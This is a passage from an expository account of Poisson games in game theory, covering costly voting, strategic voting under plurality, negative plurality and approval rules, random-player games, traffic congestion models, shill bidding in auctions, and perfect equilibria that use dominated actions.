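When one candidate leads, each additional vote makes the result more predictable, and the chance of a tie falls exponentially. The number of votes therefore grows only like the logarithm of n, the number of citizens. In an even race, the chance of a tie falls much more slowly, and the number of votes grows like n^(2/3). In both cases the expected number of votes grows without limit, but the proportion of citizens who vote tends to zero. In the earlier example, where everyone had a voting cost of 0.05, the number of votes stayed at about 32 on each side because nobody had a lower cost.

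Krishna and Morgan prove that the utilitarian choice wins with a probability that approaches 1 for any distribution of voting costs with positive density at zero. In a large election only people with very low costs vote, so the rest of the distribution has no effect. A group of 10 per cent can defeat the other 90 per cent if its members' average stake is more than nine times as high. The number of citizens need not be Poisson either. When very few people vote, the vote totals are nearly independent Poisson variables even if the number of citizens is known, so the same formulas apply. Krishna and Morgan also extend the result to elections in which nobody knows how support is divided between the candidates.

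The favourable result depends heavily on the assumption that costs are unrelated to preferences. If B's supporters were only half as likely as A's to have a cost close to zero, their lower participation would offset their higher stakes, and the expected result in the example would be a tie. The model also does little to explain why people vote in real elections, since expected turnout among a million citizens is below 0.3 per cent even in the evenly balanced case.

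The voting rule matters too. Suppose A needs two-thirds of the votes to win, with a coin toss if A gets exactly that share. Near this threshold, one more vote for either side can create or break a tie, but a vote for B can also turn a narrow defeat into an outright victory. For example, if the others cast three votes for A and one for B, A wins, but another vote for B cuts A's share to 60 per cent, so B wins. A vote for B is therefore about twice as likely to matter as a vote for A, which encourages B's supporters to turn out. To get twice as many votes as B, A's supporters need an average stake per citizen four times as high. Krishna and Morgan show that simple majority rule is the only one of these rules that always selects the utilitarian choice in large elections.

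## Three-candidate elections and the voting rule (2002–2012)

With two candidates, a vote can matter in only one race. A third candidate creates three possible close races, and the best vote may depend on which one occurs. A plurality voter who ranks A first, B second and C third should vote for A if A might tie with C, but for B if only B and C are close. The magnitude theorem implies that in a large electorate, one of these ties is usually far more likely than the others. Voters then have reason to consider only that race, unless it leaves part of their ballot undecided, in which case they look at the next most likely one.

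Myerson (2002), in *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games*, used this reasoning to compare voting rules. Under the rules he studied, each voter gives one point to one candidate and none to another, and the rule limits what the remaining candidate can receive:

- Plurality gives the remaining candidate nothing, so each voter supports one candidate.
- Negative plurality gives a full point, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate, and the one with the fewest votes against wins.
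- The Borda count gives half a point.
- Approval voting lets the voter choose between nothing and a full point, and so approve of one candidate or two.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

One of Myerson's examples is a symmetric Condorcet cycle, in which each candidate would lose to one of the others head to head. Suppose that everyone expects a close race between A and B under plurality:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Vote |
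|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A | B | C | A |
| 1/3 | B | C | A | B |
| 1/3 | C | A | B | A |

C's supporters vote for A because they prefer A to B and think C has no chance. A therefore expects two-thirds of the vote, B one-third and C nothing.

With 300 expected voters, the probability of a tie between A and B is about 1 in a billion. A vote for C can matter only if A and B get at most one vote each, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10¹²⁶. The magnitude of a tie between A and B is −0.057, and the magnitude of a close race involving C is −1. C's supporters are therefore right to vote for A, and their votes make the original belief correct. A wins, although two-thirds of the voters prefer C to A.

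Nothing in the voters' preferences singles out C. If they expected a race between B and C instead, B would win, and if they expected one between A and C, C would win. In another equilibrium, everyone votes for their favourite and each candidate expects a third of the vote. But as Durand and colleagues note, Mark Fey argued in 1997 that plurality equilibria with three serious candidates are unstable. If a poll put one of the three slightly behind, that candidate's supporters would start to leave.

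Under plurality voting, even a candidate whom everyone ranks first can get no votes in equilibrium. Suppose that all voters rank C first, half rank A second and half rank B second. If they expect a race between A and B, each votes for their second choice. With 100 expected voters, the chance of a tie between A and B is 4 per cent, while the chance that a vote for C would affect the result is about 1 in 10⁴⁰. No voter therefore gains by switching to C alone, although everyone would be better off if they all switched.

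### Rules that keep all three candidates in contention

Myerson calls plurality a best-rewarding rule, because a ballot raises one candidate above the other two. Negative plurality is worst-punishing, because a ballot lowers one candidate below the other two. Negative plurality removes the equilibria in which voters disregard a candidate. In the Condorcet cycle, voters who expected a race between A and B would each vote against A or B. Nobody would vote against C, so C would win easily and their expectation would be wrong.

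The same mechanism keeps bad candidates in the race. Suppose that half the voters rank A first and B second, the other half rank B first and A second, and everyone ranks C last. If they all voted against their favourite's main rival, C would again win with no votes against. Some people must therefore vote against C, but if too many did, C would no longer be a threat and those voters would go back to voting against A or B.

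In the symmetric equilibrium, the expected numbers of votes against the three candidates are nearly equal. If a second choice is worth half as much as a first and an average of 10,000 voters take part, A and B each receive about 3,310 votes against them on average, and C receives about 3,380. C, whom everybody likes least, wins about 8 per cent of the time.

This balance is so delicate that voters probably could not find it. Durand and colleagues use a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which voters respond only to expected vote shares, not to the small differences that remain in a finite electorate. Under that definition, for almost all distributions of preferences, negative plurality has no equilibrium. In simulated election campaigns, where part of the electorate adjusted its votes after each poll, voting never settled down.

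Under approval voting, all voters approve a candidate whom everyone ranks first, and none approve a candidate whom everyone ranks last, because they can't do better by voting any other way.

Approval voting also removes the biased equilibrium in the Condorcet cycle. If voters expected a race between A and B, A's supporters would approve of A alone, and C's supporters would approve of C and A. B's supporters would approve of B and have to decide whether to approve of C, their second choice, as well. Since C's supporters approve of both A and C, C can draw level with A only if almost none of A's supporters vote. A close race between B and C for first place requires both this and nearly equal numbers of B's and C's supporters. In a large electorate, an approval for C is therefore much more likely to defeat A than to defeat B, so B's supporters approve of C too. A and C then each expect approval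 from two-thirds of the voters and B from only one-third, which contradicts the belief that A and B were the main contenders.

An earlier version, *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games* (1998), also considers elections in which two of the three candidates share a position. If voters treat these two alike, the result agrees with majority rule only when the voting rule is balanced between rewarding the best and punishing the worst.

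For example, let A and B be identical left-wing candidates and C a right-wing one. If 60 per cent of voters are on the left, under plurality they split evenly between A and B, and C wins with 40 per cent. If only 40 per cent are on the left, under negative plurality 40 per cent of voters vote against C and 30 per cent against each of A and B, so the left wins despite being in the minority. Under the Borda count and approval voting, the majority's side wins in both cases.

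### A majority favourite who loses under approval voting

Approval voting does not always elect a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each rival head to head, though these examples suggested that it might. Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting*, found a large Poisson game in which a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first loses in equilibrium.

An election with three groups of voters shows how this can happen:

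| Share of voters | Order of preference | Approve of |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A, C, B | A |
| 20% | B, A, C | B |
| 55% | C, A, B | C and A |

C would beat A by 55 to 45 and B by 80 to 20. But A wins the approval vote with 80 per cent, against 55 for C and 20 for B.

C's supporters approve of A because they fear B, which is rational even though B has by far the lowest score. Everyone who approves of C also approves of A, so A and C can tie only if no one who approves of A alone turns up, an event with magnitude −0.25. A and B can tie if turnout is unusually high among B's supporters and unusually low among everyone else, which has magnitude −0.2. With 1,000 expected voters, a tie between A and B is more than 10¹⁹ times as likely as one between A and C. By approving of A, C's supporters are therefore far more likely to stop B from winning than to stop C from winning.

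In another equilibrium of the same election, everyone expects a race between A and C. C's supporters then approve of C alone, B's supporters approve of B and A, and C wins by 55 to 45. Núñez's example also has both an equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner and one that doesn't. Approval voting therefore doesn't entirely remove the danger of self-confirming beliefs.

However, the bad equilibrium requires unusual preferences, such as those in the example, where nobody ranks A last. If 1 per cent of voters moved from the largest group to the order C, B, A, they would approve of C and B. They could then offset some of the voters who approve of A alone. A tie between A and C would become more likely than one between A and B, so C's supporters would stop approving of A.

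Durand and colleagues proved that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins in at least one approval equilibrium. They also drew 10,000 preference distributions at random and searched for equilibria like the bad one above, in which voters' choices depend only on the order of their preferences. Of the distributions with a Condorcet winner, only 0.1 per cent had such an equilibrium in which that candidate lost.

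In their simulated campaigns, the Condorcet winner won 99.96 per cent of the time under approval voting, 66.1 per cent under plurality and 49.5 per cent under negative plurality. Plurality did badly mainly because the campaigns began with a random poll. About a third of these polls left the Condorcet winner out of what looked like the closest race, and under plurality, voters kept focusing on that race. Real polls usually reflect voters' preferences to some extent, so the simulations may exaggerate how often plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

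### A majority divided by doubt

Bouton and Castanheira (2012), in *One Person, Many Votes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about approval voting when a majority is divided. In their model, a majority prefers both A and B to C but disagrees about which of the two is better, and a minority supports C. Their 2008 working paper of the same title mentions Nicaragua's 2006 presidential election, which Daniel Ortega won with 38 per cent of the vote because two right-wing candidates split the majority.

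The model is an extended Poisson game in which the majority is divided because its members have different information. A is the better candidate in state α and B in state β. Every majority voter gets 1 if the better of A and B wins, 0 if the worse one wins, and −1 if C wins.

In one of Bouton and Castanheira's examples, states α and β are equally likely and 40 per cent of voters support C. In α, 36 per cent have information favouring A and 24 per cent have information favouring B, and in β these figures are reversed. If each majority voter supported only the candidate their own information favours, C would win with 40 per cent. Under plurality, the majority can prevent this by uniting behind A or B, but it would then elect the same candidate in both states and be right only half the time.

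Approval voting has a single equilibrium in this example. In each part of the majority, 57 per cent approve of both A and B, and the others approve only of the candidate they think is better. The expected scores are:

| State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 49.7% | 44.5% | 40% |
| β | 44.5% | 49.7% | 40% |

As the electorate grows, the probability that the better candidate wins approaches 1 in both states. Majority voters who lean towards A know that they may be wrong, so if A were far ahead of B, they would worry about B losing in state β and would approve of both. They would do the same if C were close behind. But if everyone in the majority approved of both, C would be no threat, A and B would be level, and a vote for A alone would be very likely to decide between them. In equilibrium, the proportion who approve of both balances these considerations. When C's supporters make up only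 25 per cent of the electorate and the majority's information is equally good, nobody needs to approve of two candidates.

Bouton and Castanheira's result differs from Núñez's because majority voters in the divided-majority model would change their ranking of A and B if they learned the state, whereas rankings in Núñez's example are fixed. Supporters of the majority favourite in that example have no doubts about their candidate, so doubt does not lead them to seek a balance between the two leaders. According to the working paper, approval voting can have several equilibria if voters are certain that their candidate is the better one. Its result still holds with some fixed-ranking voters if there are few enough of them, and the published article likewise requires voters' common interest in the better candidate to be strong enough.

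The result also doesn't extend to all elections with uncertain voters. Goertz and Maniquet found in *On the informational efficiency of simple scoring rules* (2011) that no simple scoring rule aggregates information efficiently in Poisson games with three candidates.

### How the order of likely ties depends on the model

In a Poisson game, the numbers of each kind of ballot are independent, but the candidates' totals under approval voting are correlated because one ballot can count towards two candidates. This correlation made a tie between A and C so unlikely in the example with three groups, and it would change if the election were random in another way.

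Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, assumed a known number of voters and a small probability that any single approval goes unrecorded. These errors are independent, even for two approvals on the same ballot. Each candidate's most likely tie is then with the expected winner, and the expected winner's most likely tie is with the runner-up. Voters therefore approve of everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and of the expected winner if they prefer that candidate to the runner-up. Laslier proved that a Condorcet winner always wins under these assumptions.

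In the example with three groups, A is the expected winner and C the runner-up, so under Laslier's rule C's supporters stop approving of A, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Nuñez (2007), in *Approval voting and the Poisson-Myerson environment*, presented an early version of the counterexample as a contrast to Laslier's findings.

The choice between the two models matters beyond this example. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games* (Durand, Macé and Nunez, 2019) studied equilibria that survive small changes in the expected shares of each ballot. With three candidates, all such equilibria conflict with the common assumption in earlier work that candidates with higher scores are more likely to be in a close race.

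One may therefore object that conclusions about voting rules depend on the Poisson assumption that ballot counts are independent. Bouton and Castanheira reply that the order of the ties would be the same if the number of voters were fixed and each drew a type independently. Myerson had shown in 2000 that a magnitude of μ in the Poisson game becomes log(1 + μ) with a fixed number of voters. The values of −0.2 and −0.25 in the example become −0.223 and −0.288, so the tie between A and B remains the more likely one. Their reply addresses the random number of voters, but not Laslier's model, in which errors affect single approvals instead of whole ballots.

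Both kinds of model also assume that voters know exactly what vote shares to expect. Durand and colleagues focus on equilibria that survive small changes in these shares, partly to address this criticism. The bad equilibrium in the example passes their test, but only for very small changes. With 1,000 expected voters, the probability of a tie between A and B is below 1 in 10⁸⁸. A voter who thought there was even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the race between A and C was much closer than the polls suggested should take that possibility into account.

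## General random populations and the origin of the Poisson case (2004–2026)

The number of players in a game may well follow a distribution other than the Poisson. In *Random-Player Games* (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2004), Milchtaich developed a theory for almost any random population, requiring only that the number of players be finite and have a finite average. Ordinary games, Bayesian games and Poisson games are all special cases. The theory therefore helps to distinguish results that depend on the Poisson distribution from those that follow from population uncertainty in general.

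### Players as random points

The theory models the players as a finite point process. Each possible type is a point in a space, such as a position on a line. The process places a random but finite number of markers in the space, and each marker is a player whose type is the point where it lands. Several markers may land on the same point if a type is a list of attributes, but at most one can if a type stands for one particular person.

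An ordinary game is a process that always marks the same points. In a Bayesian game with three players, the space has a separate region for each player's possible types, and the process marks exactly one point in each region. For an extended Poisson game, Milchtaich adds a point for each state of the world and treats the state as a fictitious player with a single action.

In the example with one player or a million, the usual model of a Bayesian game failed because it assigned beliefs even to people who are not in the game. A point process avoids this problem because beliefs are assigned only to markers. A type A player's belief is the distribution of the other markers, given that a marker picked at random is of type A. With finitely many types, this is the size-biased rule.

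An equilibrium can exist even when the number of players does not follow a Poisson distribution. Milchtaich proved that a random-player game with bounded payoffs has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if there are finitely or countably many types and each type has finitely many actions.

The theory also covers correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private recommendations and nobody gains by ignoring them. For example, in the one-sided election with two expected citizens and a voting cost of 0.2, a mediator who can see who is present could tell one citizen to vote and the others to stay home, and all of them would comply.

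But a mediator may have to rely on the players to find out who is there, and Milchtaich points out that players can then conceal their presence. In the example, if the others come forward, a citizen who does the same has a 43 per cent chance of having to vote and an expected payoff of 0.914. The arrangement fails because a citizen who hides and stays at home expects 0.932, since someone else is probably available to vote.

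### When all players share one belief

All players hold the same belief about the others if and only if their types are independent draws from one distribution, whatever the number of players. Milchtaich credits this result to the probabilist Olav Kallenberg.

If types are drawn independently, players share one belief, because a player's own type contains no information about anyone else. For the converse, suppose everyone shares one belief, and consider only games with n players, listed in random order. The first player's belief about the other n − 1 does not depend on the first player's type, so that type is independent of the rest. Because the order is random, the same is true of every player, so all n types are independent of one another.

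The distribution of types could still depend on the number of players. If type A were more common in large games, a type A player would expect more other players than a type B player would, so the two would hold different beliefs about the number of other players.

With infinitely many types, environmental equivalence requires a Poisson process, in which the number of players in any part of the type space has a Poisson distribution and the numbers in separate parts are independent. For example, if types are voting costs between 0 and 1, a player who learns how many citizens have costs below 0.1 learns nothing about how many have higher costs.

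Independence between separate parts of the space is almost enough to produce a Poisson process. The remaining conditions are that no single point has a positive probability of containing a player and that no two players ever share a point. If the space is cut into many tiny pieces, each piece contains a player with only a very small probability, independently of the others, and the sum of many independent rare events is Poisson. Milchtaich notes that rare events that happen independently in different places or to different people roughly meet these conditions.

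Participants and an outside observer can also agree about the number of players but disagree about their types, as when a single coin toss decides everyone's type. The disagreement can be less extreme. Suppose that two states are equally likely, and that one-third of the players are of type A in the first state and two-thirds in the second. The total number of players is Poisson with a mean of 6 in both states, so a player learns nothing about the total from taking part.

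However, a player's own type reveals something about the state. A type A player thinks the second state is twice as likely as the first, so expects 3.3 others of type A and 2.7 of type B. A type B player expects the reverse, and an outside observer expects three of each. Jury elections with the same expected turnout in both states have this structure. Voters in them agree about how many others will vote, but not about what signals the others have received.

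### Potential players with numbers

A modeller could instead start with an endless list of potential players, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each finite group some probability of being the group that plays. Milchtaich proved that, whatever those probabilities are, the participants cannot all have the same belief about how many others there are if their number has no upper limit.

The proof is short. Take a candidate who plays with some positive probability p, let λ be the expected number of players, and suppose that every participant gives a total of n players the same probability q(n). The probability that there are n players and that this candidate is among them is then p × q(n). Adding up over all candidates gives λ × q(n). This sum must also equal n × Pr(n), because a game with n players contributes n times to it. Therefore q(n) = n Pr(n)/λ, and dividing p × q(n) by Pr(n) gives

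Pr(the candidate plays, given n players) = pn / λ

This probability cannot exceed 1, so n cannot exceed λ/p. If two players are expected and one candidate plays a tenth of the time, no game can have more than 20 players.

Two attempts to get around the result fail because participants end up with different beliefs about how many others are playing. If candidates always join in numerical order, candidate 50 knows on joining that at least 49 others are playing, while candidate 1 has no such guarantee. Beliefs are closer if candidates join independently, with probability 1/2 for candidate 1, 1/4 for candidate 2, 1/8 for candidate 3 and so on. The expected total is then 1, and each participant subtracts her own probability to get the expected number of others, so candidate 1 expects 0.5 others and candidate 10 expects about 0.999. Equal positive probabilities would remove this difference, but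 with infinitely many candidates the expected total would be infinite.

Milchtaich's result limits the auction models of the 1980s, which assumed that all potential bidders, once selected, would hold the same belief about the number of their rivals. McAfee and McMillan had shown that a modeller can satisfy this assumption for any distribution of the number of bidders that has an upper limit. Milchtaich showed that the assumption cannot hold for geometric or Poisson numbers of bidders if the potential bidders form a list. The problem is small in practice, because if a million people on a list each bid with a probability of two in a million, they hold identical beliefs that are almost exactly Poisson.

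The problem disappears when the potential players form a continuum, such as all the points between 0 and 1. Each player then has probability zero of taking part, so the bound λ/p no longer applies. One can draw the number of players at random, then choose that many points uniformly at random from the interval.

With a continuum of potential players, participants can share any belief about how many others are playing. To make them believe that they have k companions with probability b(k), the modeller sets the probability of n players in total to b(n − 1)/n, for every n from 1 upwards, and assigns the remaining probability to having no players. If b is the Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, the game has no players with probability 0.568, and the expected number of players is only 1. Participants have the same beliefs as in a Poisson game with a mean of 2, so the two games have the same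 equilibria. The difference matters only to an outside observer, who would be wrong to use the participants' beliefs to forecast the number of players.

### Many people who each rarely take part

Myerson singled out Poisson games by their properties. Roberto Cominetti, Marco Scarsini, Marc Schröder and Nicolás Stier-Moses instead derived them in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* as the limit of games in which each person on a finite list takes part independently. In this limit, the list grows, the largest participation probability shrinks to zero, and the expected number of participants of each type approaches a fixed value.

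Their theorem applies to any such sequence of games with bounded payoffs. If we select an equilibrium of each game, and the expected number of participants of each type who choose each action converges as the list grows, then the limit is an equilibrium of the Poisson game.

The proof first uses a Poisson distribution to approximate the number of people who choose a given action, which is a sum of many independent rare events. For any event, the true probability differs from the Poisson probability by at most the largest participation probability on the list. For example, if 200 people each take part with probability 0.01, the probability that nobody takes part is 0.134, compared with 0.135 under the Poisson distribution.

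The numbers choosing different actions also become independent. On a finite list they are slightly dependent, because a person who chooses one action cannot be counted under another, but this dependence vanishes as participation probabilities fall. Each person counts only the others, which lowers the expected numbers by at most that person's own participation probability. In the limit, everyone therefore faces the same independent Poisson numbers, and an action that was best on the long lists is still best.

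This helps to justify giving each type a single strategy. On the finite lists, equilibria need not be symmetric, so two people of the same type may behave quite differently. As the lists grow, only each type's average behaviour continues to matter. The theorem does not show the converse, that every equilibrium of a Poisson game is the limit of equilibria on finite lists.

The result requires people to take part independently, so a storm that keeps half the electorate at home would violate its assumptions. It also requires each person's participation to be unlikely. If 1,000 people each vote with probability 0.6, the standard deviation of turnout is 15.5, whereas a Poisson number with the same mean has a standard deviation of 24.5. The limit therefore describes the number of cars passing a junction in ten minutes better than turnout in a national election where most people vote.

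### Traffic as a Poisson game

In a congestion game, each player chooses a route made up of one or more roads, and the time spent on a road depends on how many cars use it. Cominetti and colleagues show how to calculate the travel times in the continuum game whose equilibria match those of a Poisson congestion game. If a road takes c(k) minutes with k cars on it, they replace this travel time by

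č(x) = the average of c(1 + X), where X is Poisson with mean x

Here x is the expected number of cars on the road. By environmental equivalence, a driver who takes the road expects to meet x other cars, for a total of x + 1 including her own.

Suppose that ten drivers are expected and can take either a motorway, which always takes 50 minutes, or a narrow road, which takes k² minutes with k cars on it. In a continuum model with the original travel times, 7.07 drivers choose the narrow road, because 7.07² is 50. If x is the expected number of drivers on the narrow road, the adjusted travel time is x² + 3x + 1. The driver's own car adds 2x + 1 to x², and the random variation in traffic adds x. Setting the adjusted time equal to 50 gives 5.66 expected drivers on the narrow road in the Poisson game.

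The adjustment also makes the prediction more definite. Suppose that a road takes ten minutes with up to 20 cars and 15 minutes with more. The original travel time is flat except for one jump, but the adjusted time always rises with expected traffic, because heavier expected traffic makes it more likely that there will be more than 20 cars. If every road's original travel time rises at some point, the expected traffic on each road is the same in all equilibria. Travel times may also grow without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than k!.

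A well-known road network shows how much a single car can matter. Two routes lead from start to finish, and each has one road that always takes an hour and one whose travel time rises with traffic. A shortcut that takes no time lets drivers use both variable-time roads and avoid both one-hour roads. In a continuum model where a variable-time road takes an hour if all traffic uses it, everyone takes the shortcut and travels for two hours. Without the shortcut, traffic would split evenly and the journey would take an hour and a half.

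Cominetti and colleagues compare this with a Poisson game that has one expected driver, where a slow road takes one hour for each car on it. The shortcut is then useless, since even a driver who meets nobody needs an hour for each slow road. The same method works with more traffic if d drivers are expected and a slow road takes k/d hours with k cars:

| Expected drivers | Expected number taking the shortcut | Expected journey in hours | Expected journey without the shortcut |
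|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 1.51 |
| Continuum | All | 2 | 1.5 |

With 100 expected drivers, the continuum model is already a good guide to average behaviour, but it predicts constant traffic on each road, whereas the Poisson game predicts random traffic. Cominetti and colleagues plotted the number of cars on a Dublin road in each ten-minute period between 7:00 and 7:30 on Thursdays in 2017 and 2018. The counts varied from week to week roughly as Poisson numbers with the same means would. These data cover one stretch of road at one time of the week, and earlier studies support the Poisson pattern mainly for moderate congestion.

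### Which results need the Poisson distribution

Several results about Poisson games require only that players share a belief, so they hold for any distribution of the number of players. For example, splitting a type into subtypes with identical payoffs creates no new outcomes. The argument requires that the subtypes have the same beliefs and that expected payoffs depend only on average behaviour. Both conditions hold whenever players draw their types independently of the number of players.

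The equal division of votes in the costly election with two camps also holds beyond the Poisson case. Let λ and μ again be the expected votes for the left and the right. If the others cast 2k + 1 votes, the left is μ/λ times as likely to be one vote behind as one vote ahead, however likely that total is. Supporters of both camps can therefore be indifferent between voting and abstaining only if λ = μ, and each side still wins half the time. Turnout does change. With a voting cost of 0.05 and a geometric number of citizens, the expected vote for each side is about 25 instead of the 32 in the Poisson case, because participants put more weight on large electorates, in which a single vote matters less.

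The theory of magnitudes depends much more on the distribution. With a geometric number of voters, the probability that hardly anyone else votes falls only in proportion to 1/n², where n is the expected number. No event that can happen in a tiny electorate therefore has a probability that shrinks exponentially. For expected vote shares of 0.55 and 0.45, a voter's probability of a tie among the others is:

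| Expected votes | Poisson | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000084 | 0.00076 |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.0000097 |

In the geometric case, the ratio between the probabilities of a tie in each of two lopsided races approaches a fixed number instead of growing without limit. The results for three candidates relied on voters ignoring every close race except the most likely one, which they can no longer do.

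Zeng (2026), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, studies shill bidding, in which a seller or a buyer bids under invented names. The number of buyers must be uncertain, because if everyone knew it, an extra bidder would reveal the fraud. Zeng introduces the model with a Poisson number of buyers, but the main theorems hold well beyond that case. They assume only that buyers share one belief, that every number of buyers is possible, and that buyers' valuations meet a standard technical condition.

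Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller accepts no bid below 0.5, the minimum that maximises revenue. In a first-price auction that reveals the number of bidders, a buyer who values the object at 0.9 bids 0.589 against one rival and 0.651 against two. A seller with two real buyers can therefore raise the price by inventing a third. If the auction conceals the number, an invented bidder does not change anyone's bid.

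Zeng shows that a revenue-maximising auction that reveals the number of bidders cannot both deter shill bids by a seller who knows the buyers' valuations and guarantee that no buyer makes a loss. Such an auction also cannot deter shill bids by both the seller and the buyers. A first-price auction that conceals the number deters shill bids by both sides and guarantees that no buyer makes a loss. It is essentially the only revenue-maximising auction with a concealed number that does all of this.

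The distribution of the number of buyers affects the bids in this auction but not the protection against shill bids. With two expected buyers, a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 bids 0.625 if the number of buyers is Poisson and 0.66 if it is geometric. The theorems do not cover a binomial number of buyers, because it has a maximum. They require both a shared belief and an unlimited number of buyers, so the potential buyers in Zeng's model cannot form a numbered list either.

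In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) use a Poisson game to ask whether hiding how a computer system works makes it safer. A random number of hackers each choose to look for flaws in either an open system or a closed one. Only the closed system has a search cost. Some hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious hackers exploit them and tend to value a discovery more. Only hackers who expect a large reward search the closed system, so it attracts a higher proportion of malicious hackers. The first hacker to find a flaw there is therefore more likely to be malicious than in the open system.

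Park and Park write that the Poisson assumption is not essential and mainly simplifies the calculations and the proof that an equilibrium exists. Their argument does require that a malicious hacker and a well-meaning one with the same skill and motivation see the same chances of success. A shared belief ensures this, but the condition could fail if malicious hackers were especially common in large crowds.

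They also prove that malicious hackers are more likely to be first to find a flaw in the closed system, even allowing for the chance that nobody searches it, if the expected number of hackers is large enough and very high motivation is sufficiently more common among malicious hackers. Park and Park consider the required numbers realistic because a system with five expected searchers goes unsearched with a probability of at most 0.007. This reasoning depends on the distribution of the number of searchers. If it were geometric with the same mean, the probability would be 0.167, and a system would need nearly 150 expected searchers to bring it down to 0.007.

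Kalai and Shmaya (2013), in *Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, look for strategies that work for any sufficiently large number of players, so they don't need to choose a distribution for that number. They regard the Poisson model as a clever solution to a special case. Everyone driving on the right is a strategy of the kind they want, but driving on the right only when the number of drivers is even is not. Players in their model treat the share of players taking each action as certain to equal its expected value, and they ignore their own effect on the outcome. This works well for someone who wants to give more to charity than 90 per cent of other donors, but, like a model with a continuum of voters, it cannot explain costly voting.

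## Which equilibria of a Poisson game are credible (2009–2017)

Every Poisson game has a Nash equilibrium, but many have several, and some of these are implausible. De Sinopoli and González Pimienta give an example in which the number of people is Poisson with mean n, and each person chooses whether to go out to a social event or stay at home. A person gets 1 if she goes out and meets at least one other person there, and 0 otherwise.

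If everyone goes out, going out is worth 1 − e⁻ⁿ on average, so nobody wants to stay home. But "everybody stays home" is also a Nash equilibrium, because a person who went out alone would get 0, the same as at home. This second equilibrium is hard to believe because going out is never worse than staying home, and is better if there is any chance that someone else will go out.

Staying at home is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action does at least as well against every strategy of the others and better against at least one. The chance of being the only player rules out some implausible equilibria in elections, but not the equilibrium here in which everybody stays at home, because then nobody is at the event however many players there are.

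### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a test that removes such equilibria from ordinary finite games. It assumes that players sometimes choose an action by mistake. In a perturbed game, every player must play each action with at least some small probability, and in equilibrium plays any action that is not a best response with only that minimum probability. A perfect equilibrium of the original game is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

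Suppose that 100 people are expected in the going-out game and that each goes out by mistake with probability 0.01. Anyone who goes out now meets another person with probability 0.63, so staying at home is no longer a best response. If mistakes are rarer, this probability is lower but still positive, so "everybody stays home" is not a perfect equilibrium.

In an ordinary finite game, no perfect equilibrium uses a dominated strategy. A player's expected payoff is an average over the combinations of actions the others might choose. If a strategy is dominated, some alternative does at least as well against every combination and better against at least one. Once mistakes give every combination a positive probability, the alternative has a higher average payoff, so the dominated strategy cannot be a best response.

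Every Poisson game has a perfect equilibrium, but De Sinopoli and González Pimienta found that players may use dominated actions in such an equilibrium (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2009).

### A gamble that is never better

Their main example has two players on average, all of one type. A safe action always gives a payoff of e⁻², about 0.135. A gamble gives 1 if exactly one other player chooses the safe action and exactly one other gambles, and 0 otherwise.

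If the others gamble with probability q, the number of other gamblers is Poisson with mean 2q, and the number of others who play safe is Poisson with mean 2(1 − q). The two numbers are independent, so the expected payoff of the gamble is

[2q e^(−2q)] × [2(1 − q) e^(−2(1 − q))] = 4q(1 − q) e⁻²

| Probability that each other player gambles | Expected payoff of the gamble | Payoff of the safe action |
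|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 1/4 | 0.102 | 0.135 |
| 1/2 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 3/4 | 0.102 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.135 |

The product q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, so the gamble's payoff never exceeds the safe action's, and equals it only when q is 1/2. The safe action therefore dominates the gamble. Any mixture that includes the gamble is also dominated, since a player could replace the gamble with the safe action.

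Yet it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to gamble with probability 1/2, because both actions then give the same payoff. It is also a perfect equilibrium. Players already choose each action half the time, so requiring them to choose each with probability at least 0.01 does not affect them. The same is true for any smaller minimum, so the strategy is the limit of equilibria of these perturbed games as the minimum goes to zero.

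The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone plays safe. Players get 0.135 in both equilibria, but those who gamble in the mixed one can get less, and cannot get more, if the others behave differently than expected.

Whether this counts as a failure of perfect equilibrium depends on the definition of a dominated action. In his 2002 paper on voting rules, Myerson compared payoffs for each action profile separately. By that standard, the safe action does not dominate the gamble, because the gamble yields 1 when there are two other players, one who gambles and one who plays safe. Perfect equilibrium does exclude actions that are dominated in Myerson's sense, since mistakes give every action profile a positive probability.

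De Sinopoli and González Pimienta compare expected payoffs instead, because this matches the usual definition for ordinary games, and they think Myerson's version leaves too many actions undominated. The example supports them, because players who understand the game know that the one favourable profile never has a probability above e⁻², whatever strategy the others use, so they have no reason to gamble on it.

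### Why the usual guarantee fails

Players of one type share a strategy in a Poisson game, and only average behaviour affects expected payoffs, whereas in an ordinary game one of the other players might be certain to gamble and another certain to play safe. As q changes, the expected payoff of the gamble touches the safe payoff at one point without crossing it. At that point the gamble is a best response to a strategy that uses every action, even though it is dominated.

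This result does not depend on the Poisson distribution. De Sinopoli and González Pimienta show the same effect in a game with exactly three players, who each choose a or b. Each player gets 1 if an even number of them choose b, and 0 otherwise. A player who chooses a therefore gets 1 when the other two make the same choice, and one who chooses b gets 1 when the other two make different choices.

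If each of the other two players independently chooses b with probability q, their choices differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. Against such symmetric strategies, b is never better than a and is equally good only at q = 1/2. But if one of the others always chooses a and the other always chooses b, then b yields 1 and a yields 0. The ordinary analysis includes this case, so b is not dominated there. If only symmetric strategies are allowed, b is dominated, although it is still part of a perfect equilibrium in which everyone chooses a and b with equal probability.

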